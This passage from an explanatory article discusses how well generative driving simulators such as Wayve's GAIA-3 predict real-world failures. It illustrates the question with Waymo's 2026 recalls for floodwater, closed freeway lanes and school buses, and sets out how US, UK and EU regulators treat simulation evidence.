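These tests are closer to what a safety engineer needs than FID is, but neither replaces a paired trial. If a planner crashes in a generated world, the cause may be the planner or a flaw in that world. Perception scores can even reward a generator for drawing pedestrians too clearly, because that makes them easier to detect. For safety testing, a detector should miss generated pedestrians about as often as it misses real ones at the same distance and in the same light.

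### What Wayve has published about GAIA-3

Wayve built GAIA-3 for evaluation, so validating it matters more than validating most world models. According to EVMagz, Wayve's early internal tests showed performance in GAIA-3 aligning "more closely with real-world driving results". Wayve also says it now rejects only a fifth as many synthetic tests as before.

Both are encouraging, but Wayve has not published the figures needed to judge them. "More closely" could still leave a large gap. A reader would need to know how many pairs of simulated and real drives Wayve compared, what kinds of events they contained, and how many included a failure. If the policy drove well in nearly all the real drives, a simulator in which it never failed would agree with them almost perfectly.

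The fivefold cut in rejected tests could be from 50 per cent to 10, or from 5 per cent to 1. It also reflects only the faults that led Wayve to reject a test. A reviewer would reject a test because a pedestrian had three legs, but probably not because the pedestrian had slightly too much contrast.

The kind of match Wayve means also matters, because a simulator can rank policies correctly while underestimating how often they fail. Suppose three versions of a policy fail in 5, 10 and 20 per cent of real encounters but in 1, 2 and 4 per cent of simulated ones. A company could truthfully report a perfect correlation, and an engineer could rely on the simulator to choose which version to develop further. But the simulated failure rates are a fifth of the real ones, so they couldn't be relied on to estimate how many people the car will injure.

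DriveSafeSim, Wayve's joint project with the University of Warwick, is supposed to provide a more formal answer. According to Zenzic, a UK organisation for connected and self-driving transport, the partners want to show that simulation tools are credible sources for training and testing automated vehicles at scale, and to develop a "Fidelity Assurance Framework" for evaluating these tools. The framework would measure fidelity across the vehicle's behaviour and its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is allowed to drive itself).

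It makes sense to assess conditions separately, since a simulator may be accurate in daylight and wrong in rain at night. But dividing them by operational design domain may still be too coarse. "Urban road, night, rain" would cover both a pedestrian under a street lamp and one between two parked vans, and failure rates differ most between cases like these.

The same partners have already produced a framework for testing the datasets behind self-driving vehicles, described in the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). A Warwick professor presented it to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules for many countries. The new project has a harder task, because scenes generated from a dataset with good coverage can still be inaccurate. Wayve's role is an advantage because nobody outside the company has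 its road results. It also creates a conflict of interest, which publishing the paired results would help address.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's experience in 2026 is the best public record of how a company with extensive simulation handles unusual roads. When it announced the Waymo World Model, Waymo promised a "more rigorous safety benchmark" that would prepare its cars for rare situations before they encountered them. By August, it was reporting tens of billions of simulated miles. Its cars still drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes.

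The flood recall began with an incident on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water it might be unable to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator.

The car had therefore detected the hazard, and a sharper picture of the water would probably not have changed the outcome. Testing this fault requires a simulator that models what happens to a car in deep water, or a scoring system that penalises driving into it. Depth is hard to see from the surface, so a generated flood that looks right is not enough for the scoring system to determine whether the car should have stopped.

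As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. In May, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

The closed lanes have a longer history. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes it, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the autumn.

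| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |

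After the April cases, Waymo restricted freeway driving and introduced measures to improve its cars' awareness of closures, but the May cases followed. Eleven incidents came after the June software, which was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one.

Small visual details played a part in Phoenix, where NHTSA's document records that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it does not distinguish recognition failures from misplaced priorities. The autumn recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and the immediate remedy was to stop driving on freeways. Rivers reports no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents.

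The incidents also came in groups. All 13 spring cases happened on three dates, presumably because several cars met the same closure. This grouping matters because the 3 / n rule assumes independent trials. If a car passes the same closed ramp safely 1,000 times, it has shown only that it can handle that ramp. A simulator that generates 1,000 variations of one construction zone has the same limitation.

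Waymo filed a second recall in November, for junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). To reproduce this, a world model would have to draw the officer's signal correctly and remember it while something blocks the view, which a model with a quarter of a second of memory could not do.

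Waymo's remedy for how its cars behave around school buses also did not work as intended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's software update failed, because most of the known violations happened after the update.

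The recall filings do not cover how Waymo tested the software, so there are three possible errors in the sum of λ_i × f_i. Waymo may have left out this kind of closure, so the sum had no term for it. Simulated cars may have handled it better than real ones, which would make f_i too low. Or Waymo may have known that its cars sometimes failed but believed such closures were rarer than they are, which would make λ_i too low. Only the second error would come from how the simulator represents the world.

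Waymo could tell these two possibilities apart by rebuilding the closures of 18 May in simulation and running the software its cars used that night. If the simulated cars also drove between the cones, the simulator could have revealed the fault, but nobody had used it to test this situation. If they stopped, the simulator failed to reproduce what the cars did on the road.

The public record is also one-sided, because recalls list the faults that reached the road, but there is no public list of faults that Waymo found in simulation and fixed beforehand. The filings also don't give the number of closures that its cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. The recalls do show that Waymo still needed to check its cars on the road after tens of billions of simulated miles, including after a fix.

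### What regulators accept

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve automated driving software before a company deploys it. No federal safety standard specifies how accurate a simulator must be. NHTSA acts mainly after something goes wrong. A recall report must describe the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy, but the form has no section for simulation results. When Waymo filed its flood recall without a final remedy, NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report but did not ask for simulation evidence that the remedy would work.

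Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, despite earlier corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department's published condition does not specify whether simulated drives would count. Simulated closures could support Waymo's case, but the June software presumably passed Waymo's own tests too.

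The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for approving self-driving vehicles in advance, and the government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act requires the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It does not set a threshold for simulator accuracy, and the detailed approval rules come in secondary legislation. An authority judging a company's simulated evidence will need some way to check it, and a method from DriveSafeSim could help.

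The European Union is more explicit. Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use virtual tests if they show that the simulation tools are credible. UNECE's guidelines for assessing automated driving take the same approach and list five properties to examine:

- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
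- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits this vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive

Under the EU rules, the manufacturer has to document its simulation tools, estimate their uncertainty and compare their results with physical tests. Simulated results without that comparison aren't enough, however many miles they cover.

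These requirements are easier to meet with a hand-built simulator, whose engineers can inspect the rule for each traffic light and measure the braking model against a real car. A generative model has no such parts to check separately. It may draw the same junction differently each time, and retraining can change scenes it used to draw correctly, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison for every new version. Neither the EU regulation nor the UNECE guidelines set a general limit on how far simulated and real failure rates may differ, so an approval authority would have to decide whether 50 good matches with a dummy on a dry track are enough evidence to trust the simulation of a child between two parked vans in the rain.
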